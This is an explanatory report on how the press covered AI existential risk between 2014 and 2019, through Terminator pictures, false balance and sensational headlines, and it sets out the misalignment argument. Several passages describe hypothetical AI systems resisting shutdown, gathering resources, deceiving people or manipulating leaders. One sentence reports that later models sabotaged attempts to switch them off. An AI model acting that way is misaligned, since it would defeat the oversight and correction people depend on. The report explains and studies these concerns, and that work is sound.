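# Terminator pictures and false balance in news coverage of AI risk, 2014–2019

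## What were the warnings about AI, and how did they become news?

Between 2014 and 2019, newspapers, broadcasters and news websites turned existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) from a specialist worry into a regular story. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The people who voiced this worry included the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who worked on AI, and the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who did not. In this report, a warner is someone the press quoted as saying that advanced AI could bring catastrophe, and a dismisser is someone it quoted as saying that this worry is baseless or far too early.

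Three practices were common in the coverage. Editors illustrated stories with the killer android from the *Terminator* films or another menacing robot. Headline writers announced that robots or machines were rising up. Reporters paired a quotation from someone alarmed with one from someone who scoffed. Both the people who gave the warnings and those who dismissed them complained about this coverage. Their complaints make sense only in light of the argument behind the warnings, which had little to do with machines rebelling.

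### The argument behind the warnings

Engineers usually give an AI system an objective, and the system searches for actions that achieve it. Russell called this the "standard model" of AI in a 2019 magazine article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. A more capable system finds better ways to reach its objective, and researchers have been trying to build such systems all along.

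The problem is the objective, because people cannot write down everything they care about. Russell made this point mathematically in a short statement, which the research group AI Impacts reproduced in *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*. In his example, a system controls *n* variables, but its objective depends on a smaller number of them, *k*. The other variables don't affect the score, so the system will give up any amount of them for a tiny gain on the ones that do, and it will often push them to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, the outcome can be terrible even though the system did exactly what its designers asked.

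King Midas is the standard illustration. In *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) told a conference audience that Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. His food, drink and relatives turned to gold, and he died in misery and starvation. His wish accounted for gold but not for other things he valued, such as food and family. The strength of the gift mattered as much as the wording of the wish. If he had been able to turn only one cup a day to gold, he would have noticed the mistake early and asked for something else.

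In this kind of failure, called misalignment, a system competently pursues a goal that differs from what people want. The system does not have to be malicious or conscious.

The last part of the argument explains why switching the system off and correcting its objective might not work. A system can't achieve its objective while it is off, so if it can compare plans, a plan that keeps it running will usually score better than one that lets someone shut it down. Plans that gather money, computing power and raw materials also score better, because these help with almost any objective. Russell stressed in the 2019 article that none of this depends on a wish to stay alive; continued operation is a means to whatever goal the designers supplied.

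Because the danger grows with a machine's ability, the warnings were mostly about superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made the boldest claim in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, an interview for his publisher, Oxford University Press. He said that most final goals would lead to humanity's destruction if an agent were capable enough to achieve them fully, although most of those goals are not evil in themselves. Russell warned more cautiously that success on the present model "could well be catastrophic". In his talk, Russell traced the worry back to Alan Turing, who in 1951 discussed turning off the power to machines, and to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 about putting the wrong purpose into a machine.

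Several researchers dismissed the warnings. Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, said that AI systems would have no instinct for self-preservation unless engineers built one in. Russell replied that the behaviour would arise anyway, as a step towards any other goal, which would make it harder to remove. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the problems it was causing. Russell agreed that it might well understand them, but said this would make no difference if its objective gave them no weight. Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, thought the worry was premature and compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell argued that when to start also depends on how long a solution takes, and that nobody who spotted an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069 would wait until 2068 to begin work.

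The argument describes how things could go badly but does not establish how likely that is, and some of the people giving the warnings admitted that it left much open. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risk, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (December 2014) that these points alone do not establish a serious existential threat. The technical problem might look easier after a few more decades of research, or governments might cooperate as they did to protect the ozone layer. Russell thought that a remedy could exist. A machine that is uncertain about what people want has an incentive to let them switch it off, because their reaching for the switch is evidence that it is doing something wrong.

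### From a book to a running story

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which set out the case for concern about AI at length, appeared in 2014. Musk was already talking about the subject. According to *Worries Musk*, a digest of two *Guardian* reports, he told CNBC in June of that year that he had invested in an AI company partly to keep an eye on the technology, and he brought up *Terminator* himself. He did so before picture editors began using the film to illustrate the subject.

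In early August Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". On 24 October, answering an audience question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he guessed that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat and compared building it to "summoning the demon". Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported both remarks, along with his suggestion that some regulatory oversight might be wise.

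On 14 November the website Edge published *The Myth Of AI*, a long rebuttal by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014). Its editor said that news reports about comments by Musk and Hawking had prompted it. Lanier called the idea of a machine takeover a quasi-religious mythology and argued that the real danger lay in devices able to do physical harm, whoever or whatever controlled them. Four days later, in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014), MIRI complained that some participants in the discussion had misunderstood the standard argument and had probably not had time to read Bostrom's book. MIRI also thought that Musk's and Hawking's comments drew heavily on the book. If so, much of the public was meeting a book-length argument through a few short remarks by famous people who had not devised it.

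Hawking made his best-known remark about AI on 2 December 2014, when he told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC had asked him about an upgrade to the system he used to speak, which contained a basic form of AI. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* followed his warning with a more hopeful view from Rollo Carpenter, the creator of a chatbot called Cleverbot.

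On 11 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The letter was mild. It recommended research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do", and mentioned neither extinction nor superintelligence. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by that day, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge research centre. The published list came to include Musk, Hawking, Bostrom and Russell, as well as LeCun and Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, both of whom Russell later criticised for playing down the risk. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, listed thirteen outlets that covered the letter. Within days, Popular Science's *An Open Letter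 To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* attacked the alarm in some of that coverage.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, also expressed concern on 28 January, during a question-and-answer session on Reddit. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) quoted him as writing, "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence." Gates expected machines to do many jobs first, with good results if people managed the change well. He thought they would become a concern only a few decades after that.

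In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published a separate open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon, which the press often calls a "killer robot", selects and attacks targets without a human decision. The institute and several famous signatories supported both causes, which made them easy to confuse. But an autonomous weapon can be dangerous even when it does exactly what its owner intends, whereas misalignment concerns systems that do things their owners don't intend.

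Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, quarrelled publicly about AI risk in 2017 and 2018. In October 2019 Russell published *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers that restated the misalignment argument and proposed rebuilding AI around uncertain objectives. *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, ran an article adapted from the book under a picture of a robot hand holding a human skull. In the article, Russell explained that the danger requires no hostile emotions.

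### False balance

Journalists who paired opposed voices in stories about AI were applying an old professional norm, balance, which calls for a reporter to find legitimate spokespeople for the conflicting sides of a dispute and give each roughly equal attention. The norm protects readers from a partisan press. It also saves work, since reporters on deadline rarely have the time or training to check a scientific claim and can quote an opponent instead. False balance results when a story gives two views equal weight although the evidence or expert opinion does not support them equally.

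The best-known measurement comes from climate reporting. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) searched four leading American newspapers (the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*) for "global warming" from 1988 to 2002. They found 3,543 news stories, excluding opinion pieces and letters, and sampled every sixth one, 636 in all. They used content analysis, in which researchers code a large set of articles by fixed rules and count what they contain. In a trial run, the two researchers coded the same articles separately and reached 93% agreement.

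Of the sampled stories, 340 dealt with whether human activity contributes to warming. Of these, 52.65% gave roughly equal attention to the view that it does and the view that natural fluctuations explain all of the warming. Another 35.29% presented both sides but made clear that the human contribution was real, which Boykoff and Boykoff judged closest to the science. Stories that stressed doubt made up 6.18%, and stories that gave only the case for a human contribution made up 5.88%. In 1988 and 1989 most stories emphasised the human contribution. Equal treatment became the norm in 1990, as the issue grew more political and a small group of sceptics became regular sources.

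These categories show that a reporter can quote a dissenter without creating false balance, by telling readers which view most experts hold. Boykoff and Boykoff also coded 367 stories on what to do about warming and classed 78.20% as balanced, but that figure is weaker evidence of false balance. The blog post *Boykoff revisited* (2008), on Inkstain, accepted that the study had found a real problem in how journalists described the science. It objected that the study conflated the science with the question of what people ought to do about warming. Agreement among scientists on the cause of warming does not settle how fast governments should act, and newspapers have good reason to report several views on that.

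The study measured only the content of articles, so it cannot show what readers came away believing scientists think. This belief, called perceived expert opinion, can differ from both what experts actually think and the reader's own view. The databases preserved photo captions but not the photographs, so the study could detect a lopsided pair of quotations but could miss a picture of the Terminator.

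False balance is harder to identify in coverage of AI because there is no clear standard to compare the coverage with. Boykoff and Boykoff could compare newspapers with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, but AI had no such body in these years. Surveys found researchers divided, and when Etzioni ran one, a reply in MIT Technology Review, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same answers. Muehlhauser suggested in 2014 that the study of AI risk might be where climate science was in 1975, when a few scientists were assembling an initial case and there was no consensus. A newspaper that gave believers and doubters equal space in 1975 would not obviously have misled its readers.

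The dispute about AI also combined several questions: whether superintelligence is possible, when it might arrive, whether it would be dangerous, and whether anyone should work on the problem now. People could disagree about the date but much less about the value of research. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* argued that the press had made the disagreement look larger than it was. According to the institute, Ng cared about AI safety but gave priority to nearer problems because he expected advanced AI to take longer. The institute had an interest in making its cause look uncontroversial, but LeCun and Etzioni signed the 2015 letter, which lends the point some support. A story that gives equal space to someone who predicts doom and someone who dismisses the risk may therefore misrepresent the field, if most researchers' views fall somewhere in between.

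## Why did the people who warned about AI object to Terminator pictures?

By 2019 Stuart Russell had a rule that he would not give journalists an interview "until you agree not to put a Terminator on it". He explained the rule to Danny Fortson, who was interviewing him for the *Sunday Times*, and complained that the media put the robot on anything to do with AI. At the end of the article, Fortson admitted that the newspaper had recently printed a picture of a Terminator robot with its review of Russell's book, *Human Compatible*.

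At a meeting of the World Economic Forum, someone asked Russell when superintelligence might arrive. He guessed that it would come within his children's lifetime and stressed that he was speaking off the record. By his account, the *Daily Telegraph* published the remark less than two hours later, "complete with images of rampaging Terminator robots". Russell had given only a rough date, but the pictures suggested a war between people and machines. Dihal (2020) quoted his account in a review of his book, *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, and added that media hyperbole had made it hard for experts to talk seriously about the subject.

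Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the same complaint in 2018 on the writer Sam Harris's podcast. In MIRI's transcript, *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), he said people "on all sides of this issue" were annoyed with journalists who put a Terminator on every article about it. Harris had just called armies of malicious robots a "cartoon fear" that nobody was really talking about. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody on his side expected computers to spontaneously want to hurt people.

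A photograph of a killer android does not convey the danger that Yudkowsky had already said he expected. His example was a machine that someone builds to make paperclips. Such a machine might deceive people, but only because they would give it more resources if they trusted it. Yudkowsky compared it to a conman who lies for the money and not for pleasure. He also thought that people could build a safe machine if they knew how, but he feared that it might take two years longer than a careless one, and that someone would finish the careless one first.

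Nick Bostrom drew the same distinction, although he was discussing the idea of a robot revolt, not the choice of pictures. In *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews, he said he worried about misalignment, not that a machine would "hate or resent us for enslaving it" or become conscious and rebel. He also objected to his reputation for gloom. In The Register's *Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk’s fear of the robot uprising* (2015), he said that extremely good and extremely bad outcomes were both possible, and that he dwelt on the bad ones to see what work they called for. Khatchadourian's *New Yorker* profile of him, *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), reported that his wife teased him about "the Terminator and the robot army".

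### A Terminator above an article about careful instructions

Silicon UK's *AI Control Needs ‘Careful Consideration’ To Prevent Killer Computers* (2016) illustrates the mismatch. It reported a talk that Bostrom gave at IP Expo, a technology trade show. The article begins with his main point, that people will have to define carefully what they want smart machines to do to keep the machines from endangering them. The line under the headline adds that the risk exists even if the AI is "completely benevolent". The picture above the text is labelled "Terminator HD TV competition prize", so an editor seems to have reused an old image from a competition to win a television.

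Bostrom warned that a machine with no wish to kill people could still do so because of a mistake in its instructions. Someone who saw the *Terminator* picture first would expect to read about a machine that wants to kill people. The picture also suggests the wrong remedy, because people in the films survive by fighting the machines. Bostrom wanted designers to get the instructions right before a dangerous machine exists.

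A more accurate picture would have been hard to find. In one of Russell's examples, which Fortson quoted from the book, people ask a system to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It develops a catalyst that sets off a very fast chemical reaction between the sea and the air. The oceans recover, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere and everyone slowly suffocates. The story has no robot, weapon or enemy, and the fault lies in the wording of a request, which a photographer can't easily show.

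Some publications tried to correct the impression early on. On 14 August 2014, less than two weeks after Musk recommended Bostrom's book, TechCentral published *Our machines could one day threaten us*, which explained in its first sentence that the risks "in no way resemble the popular image of the Terminator". The site apparently illustrated the article with HAL 9000, the spaceship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL is also a menacing film machine, but it suited the argument better because it turns on the crew when they discuss shutting it down, which it treats as a threat to the mission. Russell's argument about off switches predicts much the same behaviour, so science fiction was not in itself the problem.

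### Researchers who did not share the fear

Yudkowsky's claim that all sides were annoyed has some support. The week a new *Terminator* film opened in 2019, BBC News' *Why Terminator: Dark Fate is sending a shudder through AI labs* collected complaints from researchers who were not warning about superintelligence. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI; Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge; and Joanna Bryson, who led an AI research group at the University of Bath.

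Bengio disliked the films because they did not match how engineers build AI systems. He thought superintelligence was very far off and that fundamental obstacles might prevent it. Edward Grefenstette, a research scientist at Facebook, went further and said uncontrollable, all-powerful AI was "not going to happen". Lawrence thought much of what people called AI was really the use of large amounts of computing and data to find statistical patterns.

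These researchers and the people who warned about AI objected to the pictures for opposite reasons. Yudkowsky and Russell thought the Terminator made a real danger look like fantasy, while Grefenstette thought it led readers to take an imaginary danger seriously. An editor who dropped the picture would have satisfied all three without resolving their disagreement about whether the danger was real.

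The people who warned about AI arguably had more to lose from these pictures, because the android gave their critics something easy to refute. Bengio told BBC News that the best current systems could not even control the body of a mouse. That is a good reason not to expect a Terminator soon, but misalignment doesn't require a body. The journalist Matthew Yglesias later made this objection to the BBC's report in *The case for Terminator analogies*, an article in his newsletter, Slow Boring. He pointed out that the worst damage in the films comes from Skynet, a military AI that launches nuclear missiles, and that a computer can obviously fire a missile. The harder question is whether a computer could become intelligent enough to decide to fire one.

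Bryson also objected on grounds of responsibility. She complained that the press treated AI like something dug out of the ground or found on Mars, when it was "just a technology that people use to do things". She wanted journalists to show the office cubicles of the people who develop it. Bengio also wanted more attention to what people were doing with AI, and named surveillance, inequality and warfare. For these researchers, pictures of a robot acting alone drew attention away from the companies and governments behind the technology. Pictures of developers in their cubicles would have suited Russell's argument too, since he traced the danger to the objectives that people give their machines.

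### Slaughterbots

Lawrence and Bryson told BBC News that the film might at least make people think about future wars and autonomous weapons. Russell and the Future of Life Institute had already released a film for that purpose in 2017. *Slaughterbots* is a short drama in which swarms of palm-sized drones hunt down student protesters and members of Congress and explode in their faces. Fortson found it "a tad ironic" that Russell, who had made this film, objected to Terminators.

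The two positions are consistent. The drones in *Slaughterbots* do what the people who launched them want, so the film is about misuse, not misalignment. Russell told Fortson that such weapons were already possible, and that the Swiss defence department had built one after seeing the film to find out whether it could be done. But he expected superintelligence to take much longer, perhaps most of the next 70 or 80 years, and thought this estimate was probably wrong.

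But the *Sunday Times* interview mixed the two subjects, moving within a few paragraphs from exploding drones to the problem of controlling machines more powerful than humans. A short guide to AI at the end of the article lists "Slaughterbots" and human-level AI among six technologies. A picture editor who skimmed it could reasonably have concluded that the article was about machines that kill.

### How news organisations choose pictures

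Russell made his bargain with reporters, who seldom choose the pictures. In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, Maggie Mustaklem, a design researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, explained that newsrooms usually handle visuals in a separate department and that it would be very unusual for a journalist to help choose the final photograph. A newspaper can also review Russell's book without interviewing him, so his bargain could not have prevented the Terminator picture that accompanied the *Sunday Times* review.

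The people who do choose the pictures have little time and few options. AI is mostly software, which has no obvious appearance. Mustaklem presumed that most journalists relied on stock libraries, which license ready-made pictures to publishers. A search for AI there brings up blue brains, cyborgs and robots touching screens of code. She thought these pictures had changed little in decades, although the technology had changed a great deal. Mustaklem was speaking as an outside researcher several years after 2019, but her interviewer, the journalist Marina Adami, partly confirmed her account. Adami had used such pictures in her own articles and said that abstract robots look like a safe option.

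The availability of stock images explains the use of shiny white robots better than the use of the Terminator, which has the advantage that almost everyone recognises it. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of public opinion in eight countries, cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. This doesn't show how many had seen *The Terminator* itself, but an editor could expect most readers to understand the picture at once. New films in the series came out in 2015 and 2019, each with new publicity stills.

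Editors also want people to click. BBC News observed that the choice of photograph directly affects interest in an article, and that outlets had used *Terminator* stills even for stories about fairly small advances. Lawrence assumed that articles with such pictures were clickbait, and Bryson skipped them as she would an advertisement. The BBC's report still included two *Terminator* pictures and ended with the question of whether readers would have clicked without one. Its reporter understood the objection, so ignorance cannot fully explain why outlets used these pictures.

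The lead picture may matter more in a story about AI than in one about a familiar subject. AI Snake Oil's *Generative AI models generate AI hype* argued that the picture sets an article's tone and that readers rely on it because most of them do not know how AI systems work. Readers who already understood misalignment could ignore the android, but those new to the idea had less reason to.

### Does AI risk resemble *The Terminator* after all?

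Some people who took the risk seriously thought that those warning about AI should stop disowning the film. In a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site used by many people concerned about AI risk, a pseudonymous writer called skluug argued that the film does resemble the actual concern. The basic case for concern is that people may build AI that is more powerful than they are and that may not share their goals. Both are true of Skynet, the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the films.

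Skynet's motive also fits the warnings about AI better than the people who gave them admitted. A character in the first film explains that it "saw all people as a threat". In the second, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and Skynet fights back. skluug concluded that it acts to preserve itself and not out of hatred. This closely matches Russell's claim that a machine has a reason to resist shutdown whatever its goal is. The dialogue supports skluug's reading, so Harris was wrong to use *The Terminator* as his example of machines that become malicious for no reason.

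skluug suspected that the warners were mainly afraid of sounding silly. The journalist Kelsey Piper had said in 2021 that science fiction about robots with "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on AI risk, because people who thought of such stories would find the worry ridiculous. skluug thought that denying the resemblance would only make this worse. Suppose that a warner tells an audience that the danger is nothing like the film, and then describes machines killing everyone. Listeners will wonder whether they have misunderstood or whether the speaker is hiding something, and those who brought up the film may feel stupid for having done so.

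The essay also suggested that films can help a cause. The philosopher Toby Ord had credited *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, both released in 1998, with helping build support for protection against asteroids, but he was not optimistic about repeating that success with other risks. The essay offered no evidence about how audiences respond to either way of describing AI.

Yglesias agreed with skluug but added a qualification that matters for pictures. People who saw the films once, twenty years ago, mostly remember Arnold Schwarzenegger as an android who gets into fights. If they hear that AI risk is like *The Terminator*, they may think the speaker fears a strong android with a shotgun. Yglesias accepted that they would then understandably consider the speaker an idiot. The comparison works only for Skynet, whose attack on humanity happens off screen.

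Picture editors illustrated articles about AI with the android from *The Terminator*. Someone who compares AI to the film in conversation can explain which part of it is relevant, as Yglesias recommended, but a photograph at the top of an article doesn't include that explanation. Defending the analogy therefore doesn't rebut most of the objections to the pictures.

Even Skynet is an imperfect match. It fights back after it becomes self-aware, so viewers may conclude that the danger begins with consciousness, which misalignment does not require. It also sets out to kill people, while the machine in Russell's ocean example kills them as a side effect. skluug acknowledged another difference, arguing that the real danger would be "worse than Terminator" because the films show a roughly fair fight, which humans could not expect against a superintelligence.

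The people who warned about AI did not all expect the same kind of disaster, either. The journalist Dylan Matthews wrote in Vox that an AI catastrophe would be creepier than *The Terminator*, basing his article on scenarios by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In one, AI systems seek influence over the world. Matthews took this to mean they would become good at persuading people. Christiano replied that he had meant influence over resources in general, with control of the military as a central example. skluug used the exchange to show that Matthews, in rejecting the comparison, had made the danger look less like the film than Christiano intended.

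Skynet's resistance to shutdown also looks less fanciful now, because some AI models in later experiments sabotaged attempts to switch them off, according to VICE's *Terminator Got the AI Takeover Wrong*.

### After 2019

The Terminator remained a popular illustration. In 2022 a Google employee claimed that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, was sentient. Chubb and Çetin wrote on a London School of Economics blog that images of robot uprisings were scattered across the coverage, and that most showed the Terminator. The story was about whether a program had feelings, so the Terminator was even less relevant than in stories about existential risk. Chubb and Çetin gave no count, and they were advisers to Better Images of AI, a non-profit that campaigns for different pictures. Few people had measured the practice at that point. According to Lock's *The robot or the brain?*, the evidence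 that news articles repeatedly showed AI as robots or brains was anecdotal.

Later studies of German newspapers and magazines had mixed results. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (2025) examined 818 images from AI articles published by six print outlets in 2019 and 2022–23, and found that human figures were more prominent than robots. *Robots and Code* examined only selected articles from January to September 2024 about the risks and dangers of AI, and found that they still used science-fiction images. Editors may well use ordinary photographs for most AI stories and robots for the frightening ones. If so, a study of all AI coverage could find few robots even if they were common in stories about existential risk.

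Some outlets use image generators to replace stock photographs, according to DW's *The visual AI revolution that isn't yet*, but this may not change the pictures much. Mustaklem told the Reuters Institute that the generators had been trained on the same science-fiction imagery, and when Adami asked ChatGPT for a picture of recent developments in AI, it produced a futuristic city full of robots and blue screens. Better Images of AI offers free alternatives, but Mustaklem found that none of them suited a healthcare client of hers.

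The pictures have changed less than the views of some of the people involved. Bengio told the BBC in 2019 that superintelligence was very far off, but VICE later counted him among those who think that AI could end humanity. Yudkowsky later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with his colleague Nate Soares. In October 2025, seven years after Yudkowsky complained to Harris about the Terminator, the website Mind Matters reviewed the book under the headline "Fearing the Terminator, Missing the Obvious". The illustration was a stock picture with the caption "Cybersecurity big data, robots ai innovation idea".

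## How did headlines turn a worry about goals into a story about evil robots?

Readers who ignored the robot at the top of an article about AI still saw the headline. The Future of Life Institute's January 2015 open letter is the clearest case for comparing headlines with their source, because the letter was short and public and several newsrooms covered it within days.

### Four headlines for one letter

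The title of the Future of Life Institute's letter referred to research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI, and its signatories looked forward to a possible end to disease and poverty. They asked for "expanded research" and demanded that AI systems do what people want. The only other phrase in the letter that sounds at all like a warning is "potential pitfalls", and the signatories did not name any.

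CNET, a technology news site, covered the letter on 12 January in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015). Statt opened by saying that a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind" was still decades away. He wrote that the signatories pledged to coordinate progress so that AI would not grow beyond humanity's control, but the letter contains no such pledge. He also quoted the letter accurately, so a careful reader could have noticed that it was much milder than the headline.

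The BBC's headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, nearly reversed the signatories' request. To "rein in" usually means to hold back, and they wanted more research. The article itself was better. It described a pledge to ensure that AI research benefits mankind, and it gave unemployment as an example of a short-term problem. But it also had the subheading "Rampant AI" and ended with Hawking's warning from the previous month that AI could end the human race. Hawking had signed the letter, but that warning was not in it.

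The Verge, another technology site, used Musk's name in an accurate headline, *Elon Musk and scientists agree: we need to make sure AI helps humanity*. Its reporter described the letter as "more measured" than a joke about AI and God that Musk had just shared on Twitter. The science news site Phys.org chose *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), although it illustrated the report with a humanoid robot called Roboy. These newsrooms covered the same letter at about the same time, so haste alone does not explain the headlines at CNET and the BBC.

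CNET's connection with superintelligence did have a basis in the longer research document that accompanied the letter. The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, wrote a version of it with Russell and Daniel Dewey that appeared in *AI Magazine* later in 2015. Its short-term topics include jobs, privacy and legal liability for self-driving cars. Its long-term topics include machines that resist being switched off and the possible loss of control over superintelligent systems. Tegmark, Russell and Dewey noted that an earlier panel of AI researchers had been sceptical about a sudden explosion in machine intelligence, but argued that a modest amount of research was still worthwhile, just as people insure their homes against unlikely fires.

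The document also gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own container. If engineers tell it to clean up as much dirt as possible, it will dump the same dirt and clean it up again and again. This illustrates the worry about goals, because the robot is following its instructions rather than rebelling. Tegmark and his co-authors ended by objecting that people had called their concerns "anti-AI".

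### The attack in Popular Science

Around 15 January, Popular Science published a criticism of the coverage that singled out CNET and the BBC. Its writer, malachiorion (2015), summarized it for the discussion site Slashdot in *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing AI*, which accused technology reporters of getting the story wrong "on purpose".

Popular Science also criticized how the stories were reported. Neither CNET nor the BBC had quoted anyone who helped prepare the letter. According to the magazine, reporters copied from documents online and added old remarks by Musk and Hawking, who had become "the collective voice of AI panic" although neither was an AI researcher. The article also accused many journalists of lying, but the evidence for that was thin. Reporters who make mistakes in a hurry are not lying, and the writer had already blamed the lack of interviews partly on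 speed and partly on a tactical choice that might not even be conscious.

The institute had also given journalists little information. The letter followed a three-day meeting of roughly 70 researchers at a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The organisers had not announced the meeting to the press. They invited no reporters because they wanted the researchers to speak freely, and they later declined to release a full list of attendees.

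Popular Science interviewed two people involved. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter, said it was partly meant to calm the hysteria in the press. He complained that popular journalists went for "this really extreme angle of superintelligence, and AI taking over", which he and his colleagues considered only a minor worry. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was alarmed that reporters had written about almost nothing else. She had wanted the letter to show that AI researchers were responsible people trying to build beneficial machines.

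Selman's concern was closer to the argument of those warning about AI than his dismissal of superintelligence suggests. He worried that a system given a high-level goal might achieve it by doing "something dramatically different than you could anticipate", which is misalignment. Selman and Russell disagreed about how capable such systems were likely to become, and therefore how much damage they could do, but neither was describing a machine that turns against its makers.

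The writer soon had to add an update after Musk announced that he would give the institute $10 million to distribute as grants for research on keeping AI beneficial. In a video, Musk said that some outcomes might be so bad that civilisation would never recover. The writer conceded that the article had "underplayed FLI's interest in taking immediate action related to superintelligence", or perhaps had underestimated how worried Musk was.

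Popular Science had corrected one exaggeration with another. Some of the people behind the letter did fear superintelligence, and one of them was about to pay for work on it. CNET wrongly presented their motive as the request of everyone who signed. Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni had signed a call for robust and beneficial AI, but a reader of the CNET headline would have thought they wanted protection from machines.

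### Consciousness, evil and robots

In its guide to myths about AI, the Future of Life Institute said that the headline "Stephen Hawking warns that rise of robots may be disastrous for mankind" made many researchers roll their eyes. It said such articles combine as many as three misconceptions by attributing the danger to consciousness, evil or robots. The headline mentions only robots, but the word "rise" suggests a revolt, and both that word and the picture of an armed robot that typically accompanied such stories imply that the machines are conscious and evil.

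Consciousness is irrelevant to the warnings about AI because they concern what a machine does. A heat-seeking missile feels nothing, but it is dangerous because it behaves as though it has the goal of hitting its target. Russell's reasoning about off switches requires only a system that compares plans, which chess programs already do, and nobody supposes that they have experiences.

The argument does not depend on malice either. People who build a hydroelectric dam may flood an anthill without hating ants, because they want electricity and the ants don't figure in their plans. According to the guide, a very competent machine could treat people the same way. Keeping machines from developing hostile feelings would not correct a badly chosen goal.

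The guide argued that a superintelligence would not need robots, only an internet connection. It could make money on financial markets, manipulate leaders, or pay people to do physical work without telling them what the work was for. This is the most speculative of the three replies because it assumes abilities that no system had at the time. A sceptic could reasonably doubt that software would get that far before somebody noticed, but that doubt is about how much intelligence can achieve, a question that a headline about robots does not raise.

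Coverage of Hawking's interviews shows how the robots got into the story. In December 2014 he told the BBC that "full artificial intelligence" could end the human race. The New Daily (2014), an Australian news site, quoted him correctly but opened by saying he had warned that robots could one day threaten mankind. In June 2016 he briefly described misalignment to the broadcaster Larry King, saying that once machines could improve themselves, "we cannot predict whether their goals will be the same as ours". Nature World News (2016) printed the remark under a headline saying that Hawking had warned of a "robot rebellion".

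A small change in wording altered the meaning of a speech Stephen Hawking gave in October 2016, at the opening of a Cambridge research centre on the future of intelligence. The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* reported his hope that AI might eradicate poverty and disease. It also quoted his fear that AI would bring "powerful autonomous weapons, or new ways for the few to oppress the many". RT's *Robots could be the worst thing ever for humanity, warns Stephen Hawking* left out "the few" and reported that robots could develop the weapons, or new methods to "oppress the many". This turned a warning about people using AI to oppress others into a warning about robots oppressing people. RT's headline also omitted the possibility that AI could be the best thing to happen to humanity.

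### Killer robots

RT's version also conflated two dangers that the people giving the warnings had kept separate. In a 2014 newspaper article, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek had written that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it. The University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) quoted the rest of their sentence: "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all." Autonomous weapons are mainly a short-term problem, so the institute's research document listed them in its short-term half, under law and ethics.

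The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (July 2015) is about the people who would use such weapons. Its example is armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet certain criteria. These weapons would need no rare materials, so every major army could mass-produce them cheaply. The signatories feared that they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists, dictators and warlords planning ethnic cleansing. They did not suggest anywhere in the letter that the weapons might disobey their owners or take over.

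The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Media Coverage on Killer Robots* (2015) lists 1,821 articles in dozens of languages, including 594 in English. Many were versions of the same agency reports, and some were only about a question-and-answer session that Hawking was about to hold on Reddit. Many headlines were accurate. The *New York Times* reported that Musk and Hawking were among hundreds urging a ban on military robots, and *Computerworld* wrote that leading researchers wanted a ban on autonomous weapons. But Live Science told readers to "Ban Killer Robots Before They Take Over", and BuzzFeed said that Musk and Hawking wanted to save everyone from "The Terminators".

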